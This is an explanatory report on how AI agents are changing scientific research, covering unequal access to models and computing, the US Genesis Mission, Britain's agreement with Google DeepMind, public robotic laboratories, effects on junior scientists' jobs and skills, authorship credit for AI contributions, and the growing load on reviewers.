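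However, the lag may be growing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the gap between open-weight and closed models briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. A year's lag also matters more when models improve quickly. An open model may be good enough to sort data or write routine code but not to find a proof that requires the newest models.

Agents can also supply skills that small groups lack. Many scientists cannot write the software their research needs, and universities rarely offer good careers to the programmers who could write it for them. "Researchers can suddenly do things they couldn't do at all before," Matej Balog of Google DeepMind says. The company thinks agents could let small teams take on more ambitious projects, and that poorer countries and institutions could benefit most if agents become cheap enough.

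Some small teams have done well. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved their result about the Euler equations before OpenAI did, with help from commercial models. After OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to find a new bound related to the Riemann hypothesis.

But Sumner and Alpöge both work at Anthropic. Sumner's result is good evidence that people now need less training to contribute to mathematics. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can contribute, because few amateurs could afford to run about 60 copies of a leading model for a day and a half.

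Cloud laboratories do something similar for physical experiments. A biologist can send a design to Ginkgo and pay for one set of tests without having to pay for robots or a building. Someone still has to pay for each round of tests, though, and a closed loop needs many rounds.

### What the companies keep for themselves

Internal models that customers could not use at the time produced the unit-distance proof, the Navier–Stokes proof and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. According to The Rundown AI, early access gives staff at the companies that own such models time to learn how to use them well, and large inference budgets let them apply what they have learned on a large scale. The head start may last only months, but that is long enough to solve the easiest famous problems before anyone else can try.

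OpenAI offers its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, only to organisations it has approved. Companies usually set such limits because knowledge of how to design a medicine can overlap with knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The precaution is reasonable, but it lets a company decide who counts as a legitimate biologist. A large drug maker can easily prove what it does, while a start-up or a university in a country with few ties to the company may find it much harder.

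Sensitive data raises the same problem. Governments and hospitals restrict who may use some genetic, viral and medical data. Google DeepMind proposes systems that would let agents analyse this data securely and record what they do. It bases the proposal on OpenSAFELY, which gives human researchers secure access to health data. The company thinks agents could then do in days an analysis that takes years of doctoral work. If governments ran these systems, they could also set the access rules.

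King warns that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power. His own robots posed little risk of this. Adam, for example, studied yeast growth and belonged to a university. The risk is greater with general models, because the same few companies can sell them to every field and keep the best versions for their own research.

### Computing power for AI research

The imbalance is largest in AI research itself, where experiments run on computers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that spending goes toward serving customers, but no university has anything close to the rest.

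Computing power might matter less if good ideas could make up for a lack of it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offers some support for this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he writes that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing its models needed.

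Even 10^26 operations would keep 8,000 chips busy for a year if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. Finding a better algorithm takes many experiments besides the final training run, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies can also keep their best algorithms secret, so an outsider may have to rediscover them first.

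A simple model helps to show how much computing matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without computing power cannot find out which of their ideas work. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is the amount of research labour, from people and AI together, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Suppose a university group has as much labour as a company team but a hundredth of its computing power. Since 0.01^0.45 is about 0.13, the group would progress an eighth as fast.

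If agents multiplied the group's labour by ten, it would progress 3.5 times as fast as before, a little under half the company's original speed. But the company can use agents too, and if they also multiplied its labour by ten, the group would again progress at an eighth of the company's speed. Cheap agents would make both faster without narrowing the gap, unless outsiders also got more computing power.

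The exponents are assumptions, and the formula treats all research as needing the same mix of labour and computing. But academics can choose subjects that need less computing, such as theory or the testing of models that companies have already trained. They can make important discoveries in these areas, but they have little chance of independently checking a method that works only on very large models.

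### The Genesis Mission

The largest public attempt to widen access is the US Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*), which would take growth of about 7 percent a year. Its success will be hard to judge because scientists have no agreed measure of productivity. Papers are easy to count, but their number would be a poor measure because The AI Scientist can write one for about $15.

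The mission gives scientists money and connects them with AI companies and the department's national laboratories, which have supercomputers, large data sets and instruments such as particle accelerators. Companies also contribute. Google Cloud, for example, provides $40 million in AI use and credits.

The first grants went mostly to the national laboratories. In *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, Zhang (2025) reports $320 million in awards in December 2025, including $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. An open call for projects followed. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told Axios that it drew the largest response in the department's history, about two and a half times that of the next largest call (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

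In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects under the Genesis Mission, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The call had drawn responses from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). That range of applicants is a good sign that interest extends beyond a few famous universities, but it doesn't show who received the funding.

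New awards in October brought the first-year total for the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Twelve second-phase awards total $159 million, and universities lead at least six of them. The University of California San Diego, for instance, will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that others can train models on it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop a shared AI system to design and run particle accelerators, and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation of its experimental fusion device.

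These awards average about $13 million. If a project spent its whole award on agents, it could support 24 people for a year at the October median for OpenAI's researchers. The mission's entire $5 billion is about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter, though this comparison slightly understates the mission's resources because its scientists can also use supercomputers the government already owns. Still, the mission has too little money to match the companies in every area, and it probably does more good paying for things they are less likely to provide, such as a public database.

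It is too early to expect many discoveries from projects that started this year, so the more immediate question is whether the mission adds to American science or replaces other parts of it. On the day of the $5 billion announcement, the White House's senior science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that overall federal funding for research would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A wider White House plan would move billions of dollars from universities to AI and individual scientists (Chow, 2026, *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*).

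Zhang writes that Gil denies reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Even if he is right, Genesis is growing while total federal research funding shrinks, which leaves less for other research. Scientists whose work does not involve AI could lose funding, and some universities could lose the staff and equipment their researchers need to test what AI proposes. Gil told Axios that the mission's future depends on Congress appropriating more for research and writing the mission into law.

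### Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind

The British government instead agreed with Google DeepMind in December 2025 that British scientists would get priority access to four of the company's systems. Hassabis and colleagues list these as AlphaEvolve, Co-Scientist, AlphaGenome (a model that helps scientists interpret DNA) and WeatherNext (a family of weather forecasting models).

The company also promised the automated materials laboratory, which it had not publicly opened by early December 2026. Other parts of the agreement have little to do with science. Google DeepMind will explore adapting Gemini to England's school curriculum, help the government use AI in public services and work with the UK AI Security Institute on safety research. The agreement gives Britain scientific tools and brings the company closer to a large potential customer.

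Hassabis and colleagues gave no price, quota or end date for the priority access, and did not explain how the company would choose between applicants. No public figures appear to exist for how many scientists have used it. They mention that almost 190,000 researchers in Britain have used AlphaFold, but those researchers did so before the agreement and without priority. AlphaFold became widely used largely because its predictions were free to scientists everywhere.

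Priority access is also less valuable once others can use the same tools. Google began opening a version of Co-Scientist to researchers elsewhere in May 2026, so British scientists may have had only a few months' advantage with it. The arrangement would be much more valuable if it covered models that Google has not released, but the published terms do not guarantee that.

Hassabis and colleagues call the partnership a blueprint for other countries. If many countries signed similar agreements, "priority" would mean little, since they could not all be first. Countries without an agreement would get access last, and they are likely to be those least able to pay for it.

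### Public robotic laboratories

Researchers with computing credits and priority access to a model still need a laboratory to test new materials. Robotic laboratories are expensive, so public money matters even more for them than for software. According to Google DeepMind, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, has put $100 million towards a national network of them. Britain already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory.

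Nvidia and Eli Lilly plan to invest up to $1 billion in a single joint laboratory, ten times what the NSF has put towards its whole public network. The public network therefore cannot offer every kind of experiment, and its designers will have to choose which fields to serve. Chemists may get robots years before ecologists do.

Running costs also need funding. In OpenAI's study with Ginkgo, the mixtures on all 580 plates would have cost only about $7,500 at the price of Stanford's recipe. It must have cost far more to provide the robots and to employ the people who loaded them, prepared the lysate and watched for faults over six months. If a government paid for the machines but not the technicians, its laboratory would often be idle.

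Google DeepMind recommends the system that the Department of Energy uses for its large instruments, in which scientists from many institutions apply for time on shared equipment instead of buying their own. This suits a robotic laboratory, which can run one group's experiments in the morning and another's at night. Access would then depend mainly on a committee's decision rather than a scientist's budget, though committees may favour established researchers too.

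Closed loops may need laboratory time to be scheduled differently than it is for traditional experiments. A team that gets three days on a microscope can plan the whole visit in advance. An agent needs to run a batch, study the results and come back with another, perhaps six times in six months. If it has to apply again for each round, it will spend most of its time waiting.

### Depending on a few suppliers

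Partnerships between governments and AI companies make sense because the companies have models that no university could afford to train, while governments have instruments, data and scientists who can judge the models' answers. Google DeepMind adds that agents fail in ways that are hard to notice, so scientists outside the companies need access to evaluate them independently.

It compares agents to supercomputers, which governments also had to make available to scientists. But a government that buys a supercomputer can decide who uses it for as long as it works, whereas a company can raise the price of an agent, change the rules or retire the model. OpenAI, for example, was moving Prism into another product within months of its launch. Retiring a model may also prevent other scientists from repeating a study that used it.

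Switching suppliers takes work. Google DeepMind acknowledges that scaffolds written for one agent often transferred poorly to others, or even to later versions of the same company's models. It expects common standards to help, along with "skills", which are often simple text files that tell an agent how to do a task. A laboratory could write its sample preparation instructions once and give the same file to a different agent next year.

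A supplier can also compete with the scientists who use its products. The dispute over Navier–Stokes began partly because two mathematicians had put their drafts into a product of a company that was working on the same problem. A public agreement could address this by forbidding the supplier to train on scientists' unpublished work or use it in its own research, and by having outside auditors check that it complies. The published terms of the British agreement include no such ban or audits.

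Google DeepMind argues that a country's ability to use agents throughout its science may matter more than its ability to train a leading model. That view suits a company that sells agents, but it is realistic for most countries, which could not afford to train a leading model. They can reduce their dependence by buying from several companies and keeping an open model ready as a substitute. Judging by Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, switching to an open model small enough for a consumer graphics card would set a laboratory back by up to a year. Most research could withstand that setback, but a group racing a company to a discovery probably could not.

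## What is left for human scientists: training, jobs and credit

Scientists who get access to AI agents give them part of their own work, and much of the work they hand over first is the kind beginners learn from.

| Stage | What people still do | What beginners get less practice in |
|---|---|---|
| AI does bounded tasks | All five steps, with help | Literature searches, routine code |
| Agents run projects on a computer | Choose the question, judge the result, take responsibility | Data analysis, debugging, first drafts |
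| Closed loops with robots | Set the question and its limits, check the main conclusions, take responsibility | Bench work, choosing the next experiment |
| Fully automated research | Take responsibility | Every step |

The last row is still hypothetical. In the other rows, people still do the first and last steps of research, which senior scientists usually handle. Hao, Xu and colleagues followed millions of scientific careers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature*. From authors' own accounts of who did what, they found that junior scientists mostly run experiments and analyse data, and take on more of the ideas and writing as they approach leading a project. Students who have never run an experiment themselves, such as a gel, may find it hard to tell when an agent has misread the result.

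### More papers, fewer topics

The main part of the study, which Bisht's team cited, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to detect the use of AI from a paper's title and abstract. Its classifications matched those of human experts well, and it identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 percent of the total.

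Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also led projects sooner and worked in smaller teams.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years before leading a project | 8.70 | 7.33 |
| Junior scientists per team | 2.89 | 1.99 |
| Established scientists per team | 4.01 | 3.58 |

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a model that places each paper at a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then measured the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covered, which was typically 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another. The researchers call these groups "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular problem without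 building on each other's results.

Individual scientists can be more successful while their field studies fewer topics. Suppose ten geologists each publish one paper a year, each on a different volcano. Four of them adopt an AI tool that needs decades of sensor readings. Only two of their four volcanoes have such records, so all four geologists work on those two and publish three papers a year each. The group now publishes 18 papers a year instead of 10, but it studies eight volcanoes instead of ten. The real data fit this explanation, because the availability of data helped explain which topics scientists used AI to study, while a topic's popularity and funding hardly mattered.

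The 4.63 percent figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. Because fewer than one paper in 100 used AI, any overall effect would have been small.

The career advantages may also partly reflect how the researchers classified scientists. In the career analysis, they counted a scientist as an AI user after one AI paper, and people who publish a lot are more likely to have one. If each paper had a 1 percent chance of using AI, someone with 30 papers would have a 26 percent chance of counting as a user, and someone with three papers a 3 percent chance. The gains in papers and citations persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

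AlphaFold is a counterexample to the narrowing. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. AlphaFold supplied the missing data, so biologists could move towards neglected proteins. Early drug development has not yet shifted towards these proteins.

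Agents could either widen or narrow the range of problems that scientists study. The most common methods in the *Nature* study were older ones that learn patterns from large data sets, whereas an agent can read papers, write code and suggest experiments in a field with little data. But agents do best when a computer can score the result, so their use may concentrate on problems with automatic checks. Bisht's team also found that models from different companies propose similar ideas. Hao and colleagues report that the pattern has continued since 2023, but they call this evidence preliminary, and most of it predates capable agents. The individual advantage may also disappear once everyone has the same tools.

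### Jobs for junior researchers

The AI teams in the *Nature* study had 31 percent fewer junior scientists. That does not have to mean fewer junior jobs overall, because the total would stay the same if there were 45 percent more teams.

A more recent sign comes from arXiv, the online archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Contaldi (2026) found that the number of papers with a single author rose by 70 percent within a year in mathematics and in condensed matter physics. In quantitative biology it rose by 44 percent even though the total number of papers fell. Experimental particle physics, which depends on huge machines and teams, had no such rise. Contaldi, the sole author of his paper, directed an AI agent that collected the data, analysed them and wrote the first draft.

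A student might once have done that work and become a co-author. But some of the new solo papers may come from students who can now finish a project alone, and we can't tell the two cases apart by counting authors.

No published study appears to have measured how AI agents have affected the hiring of doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Studies of the wider labour market disagree about AI's effect on young workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, and a study that traced the decline within AI-adopting firms mainly to slower hiring. It also cites Danish research that found AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among young workers. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) adds that the apparent effect weakens in some settings once researchers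 account for remote work.

These results are a poor guide to hiring in science, where grants pay for many junior posts. If American universities hire fewer young scientists in 2027, the planned fall in federal research funding could explain it even if AI had no effect.

Predictions about science are gloomier than the measurements. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026) argues that professors rely on doctoral students for routine work and will have no incentive to spend time on novices once AI can do that work. It also expects AI to take many of the data-analysis jobs that astrophysicists move to when they leave the field. Google DeepMind expects junior scientists to worry that their institutions are spending on AI tokens instead of staff. At list prices, the agents used by the median OpenAI researcher already cost as much as several doctoral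 students.

However, automating a task does not always remove the job. Hill and Stein found that scientists still determine protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold, and use its predictions to help them do so. Many professors also see training students as part of their work, not only as a source of labour.

### What happens to skills

The evidence on skills is stronger, though it comes from people who are not scientists. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used GPT-5 solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent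 for people who had worked alone.

That gap was probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying from GPT-5. The second experiment tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to six percentage points, 71 percent against 77.

| How people used GPT-5 | Problems solved after it was gone |
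|---|---|
| For direct answers | 65% |
| For hints or explanations | 76% |
| Not at all, although they could | 89% |
| Had no access | 77% |

Participants chose how to use the model, so the differences within the AI group may partly reflect motivation. They also received the same pay regardless of effort, and the sessions lasted about 15 minutes. Nobody can tell from these results how several years of working with agents would affect a doctoral student.

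Other experiments also suggest that AI's effect on learning depends on how people use it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes two in which people learned to program. Access to a language model made no difference on average, but learners who had it write solutions covered more material and understood less, while those who asked for explanations understood more. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 novice software engineers in which those with AI were worse at reading and debugging code and did not work significantly faster.

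*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports an exception, an experiment in which AI helped while it was in use and the researchers detected no loss of skill afterwards. It also warns against reading too much into a well-known study of colonoscopies. That study compared doctors' work before and after they began using AI, and other things may have changed over the same period.

Google DeepMind suggests that graduate training may need "structured periods of agent-free work", just as mathematics students still prove known theorems unaided. It also wants students to have agents that help them think instead of giving them answers. The experiments support the second idea better, because people who asked AI for hints did about as well as people who worked without it. Nobody seems to have tested agent-free periods on doctoral students.

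A student would find it hard to adopt such periods alone. Six months of analysing data by hand may leave the student with better judgment but fewer papers than a rival who uses agents, and employers can count papers more easily than they can assess judgment. A university or funder could remove that disadvantage by requiring such periods of all students.

### Four levels of credit

Employers and funders also need to know what a person contributed to a paper. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi's position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, proposes four levels of AI contribution, with a different form of credit for each.

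| Level | What the AI does | Example | How the paper credits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Tool | Performs computations that people specify | AlphaFold | Citation or mention in the methods section |
| 2: Assistant | Suggests or filters options, and people decide | A chatbot for brainstorming | Acknowledgement with details of the model |
| 3: Collaborator | Forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and people validate them | AI co-scientists | Structured statement of what the AI contributed |
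| 4: Autonomous discoverer | Does the research from start to finish | Autonomous laboratories | Compulsory AI contributor section and a statement of human accountability |

Suppose a botanist publishes a paper on why a roadside daisy flowers two weeks early. At level 1, an image program counted the flowers in 5,000 photographs. At level 2, a chatbot suggested six ways to analyse the counts, and the botanist picked one. At level 3, an agent then read the literature, proposed that street lighting rather than warmth from the road causes the early flowering, and designed a greenhouse experiment to test which was responsible.

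The botanist ran the experiment and confirmed the idea. Under the scheme, the paper would identify the agent, credit it with the hypothesis and the design, describe the greenhouse test and list known limitations. The botanist would be the only author and would take responsibility for the result. If the agent had also chosen the question, run the experiment in a robotic greenhouse and interpreted the data, the paper would move to level 4, but the AI still would not be an author.

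Current rules would also make the botanist the only author, but readers would learn less. Caparelli Piochi says journals and conferences usually ask only whether authors used AI, so the botanist would make the same disclosure for a grammar check as for the agent's hypothesis. Many authors do not disclose even that. He cites a study estimating that 9 to 16 percent of papers at computer science venues involved AI, while fewer than 3 percent reported it. He thinks a ban on AI authors encourages people to hide AI's role and claim full credit. But some authors may consider help with wording too minor to mention.

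Like the autonomy scales, the scheme would have authors rate their own work and give it a single level, which would hide the fact that the botanist did all the physical work. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes a more detailed record. Many journals already list which author did which job, such as designing the study or writing the software, and the proposal would add how much AI did in each job and how independently it worked. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) would also name the person responsible for checking each AI contribution.

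### Why publishers accept only people as authors

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rules out AI authors because, as King says, an AI system cannot be held responsible. Caparelli Piochi adds that it cannot testify in a misconduct investigation or answer critics after publication. The philosopher Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, likewise argues that authorship depends less on writing the text than on authorising it.

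The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) states that both credit and responsibility belong to humans, since AI "may obscure, but does not replace" the collective human labour behind a result. More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union endorses it.

OpenAI disputed this when it released its ten mathematical results. It argued that putting human names on an entirely AI-generated proof would misrepresent who did the work, although the company took responsibility for correctness. On this view, credit and responsibility can go to different parties. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a reply from someone who helped write the declaration, who called it "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and no credit. The company does benefit, since every result credited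 to its model also advertises the model.

OpenAI still has a point. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computer science publisher, requires every author to be an identifiable human, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution and to take full responsibility. If an AI system produces a whole proof, the people who release it may take full responsibility without having made a substantial contribution. The system can meet only the contribution requirement, so the paper would have no eligible author. AI's inability to take responsibility is a good reason to keep it off the list of authors, but taking responsibility does not entitle people to credit for ideas they did not have. A separate section for AI contributions resolves most of this conflict if hiring committees read it.

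Some researchers have looked for a way around the rules against AI authors. In February 2026, four physicists listed Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, because they felt the model had made the main breakthrough. The Morning Star points out that arXiv does not accept AI authors, so Weil was officially the fifth author. The paper on the unit-distance conjecture lists only "OpenAI" as its author, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). The ACM does not currently allow collective authors, so OpenAI would have to name people to publish there. Listing only a company also leaves outsiders with no particular person to question about a mistake.

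### More papers than reviewers can read

Reviewers have to check these papers whoever gets the credit, and their number is rising fast. arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026. Contaldi counted 8,203 mathematics papers that month, excluding those also listed under computer science, up from 3,945 a year earlier. Outside computer science, submissions had grown by a steady 8 percent a year while chatbots spread. They rose well above that trend from December 2025, soon after companies released models that could work for long periods by themselves.

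The timing suggests that agents are the cause but does not prove it. Growth in theoretical particle physics, where a paper needs mostly reasoning and writing, sped up sharply in 2026, while growth in experimental particle physics slowed, which fits the explanation. But mathematics grew the most, even though a survey early in the year found that mathematicians used a popular coding agent less than researchers in other fields did.

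In October, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. It partly blamed a few very prolific authors. In mathematics, however, Contaldi found that about two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in the number of authors, and the limit does little about people who each submit one paper.

arXiv does not peer-review papers, but authors send many of them to journals that do. If those submissions also double, a mathematician who reviews five papers a year will have to review ten, or journals will have to find twice as many reviewers. Even careful reviewers miss problems, as they did with The AI Scientist's workshop paper, whose test data overlapped with its training data.

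Google DeepMind points out that good writing no longer helps reviewers pick out good research, because agents write well about weak ideas. Funders have the same problem with grant applications. Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, which makes it harder for applicants to rely on an agent's prose but costs more and may favour experienced scientists. In a simulation described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, a surge in papers lowers acceptance rates for everyone and does most harm to junior academics at less prestigious universities.

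Google DeepMind would let reviewers use agents too, starting with tasks such as finding errors. Many journals and conferences ban this, but reviewers often do it secretly. The Leiden Declaration asks authors to help reviewers by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs that a computer can check. In mathematics, this could save reviewers much of the work of checking results, but someone must still decide whether a correct result is worth publishing. In other sciences, agents are not yet reliable enough to replace reviewers. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer, for example, was too lenient.

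### Results that no person understands

AI may produce some correct results that no one can explain. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every chemical reaction and every particle physics experiment. It would transform technology, but they think scientists would still want to know how it reached its predictions.

They use a definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases knows that heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside, because the molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The oracle could give the exact pressure without giving its users any way to guess what a different can would do.

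One position is that testing is enough. Caparelli Piochi would hold authors responsible for how they validated a result, not for the AI's internal reasoning, which may never be clear. There is some support for this in medicine, where doctors can use a drug that works in trials before anyone knows how it works. Similarly, once Lean had checked the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, computer scientists had good reason to stop relying on the hypothesis, even though few people understood the proof yet.

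Mathematicians who signed the Leiden Declaration value proofs for showing why a statement is true, as well as for certainty, and warn that automation could cause a permanent loss of understanding in their field. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* takes a middle position. It expects scientists to rely increasingly on methods they do not fully understand, and proposes that the degree of autonomy and the kind of understanding required should depend on the field.

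The two sides are partly talking about different things. A test can establish that a result is true, while an explanation helps people predict where else it will hold. A doctor who knows only that a drug worked in a trial has little basis for predicting how it will affect patients unlike those in the trial. It seems reasonable to count a well-tested result as scientific knowledge even if nobody understands it, but to treat it as unfinished work.

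Better tools can sometimes help people understand what an AI has found. Krenn's group uses AI to design quantum physics experiments, and the physicists usually needed weeks to understand why a design worked. In 2021, the group introduced Theseus, a program that draws each design as a simplified network of points and lines. The physicists could then see at once why one solution worked and extend it to more complicated cases that the program had not solved.

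Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine a world where machines make the discoveries, and mathematicians understand them and decide which questions to pursue next. Understanding discoveries and choosing questions are the parts of research that take longest to learn, and until now most people have learned them by making discoveries of their own.
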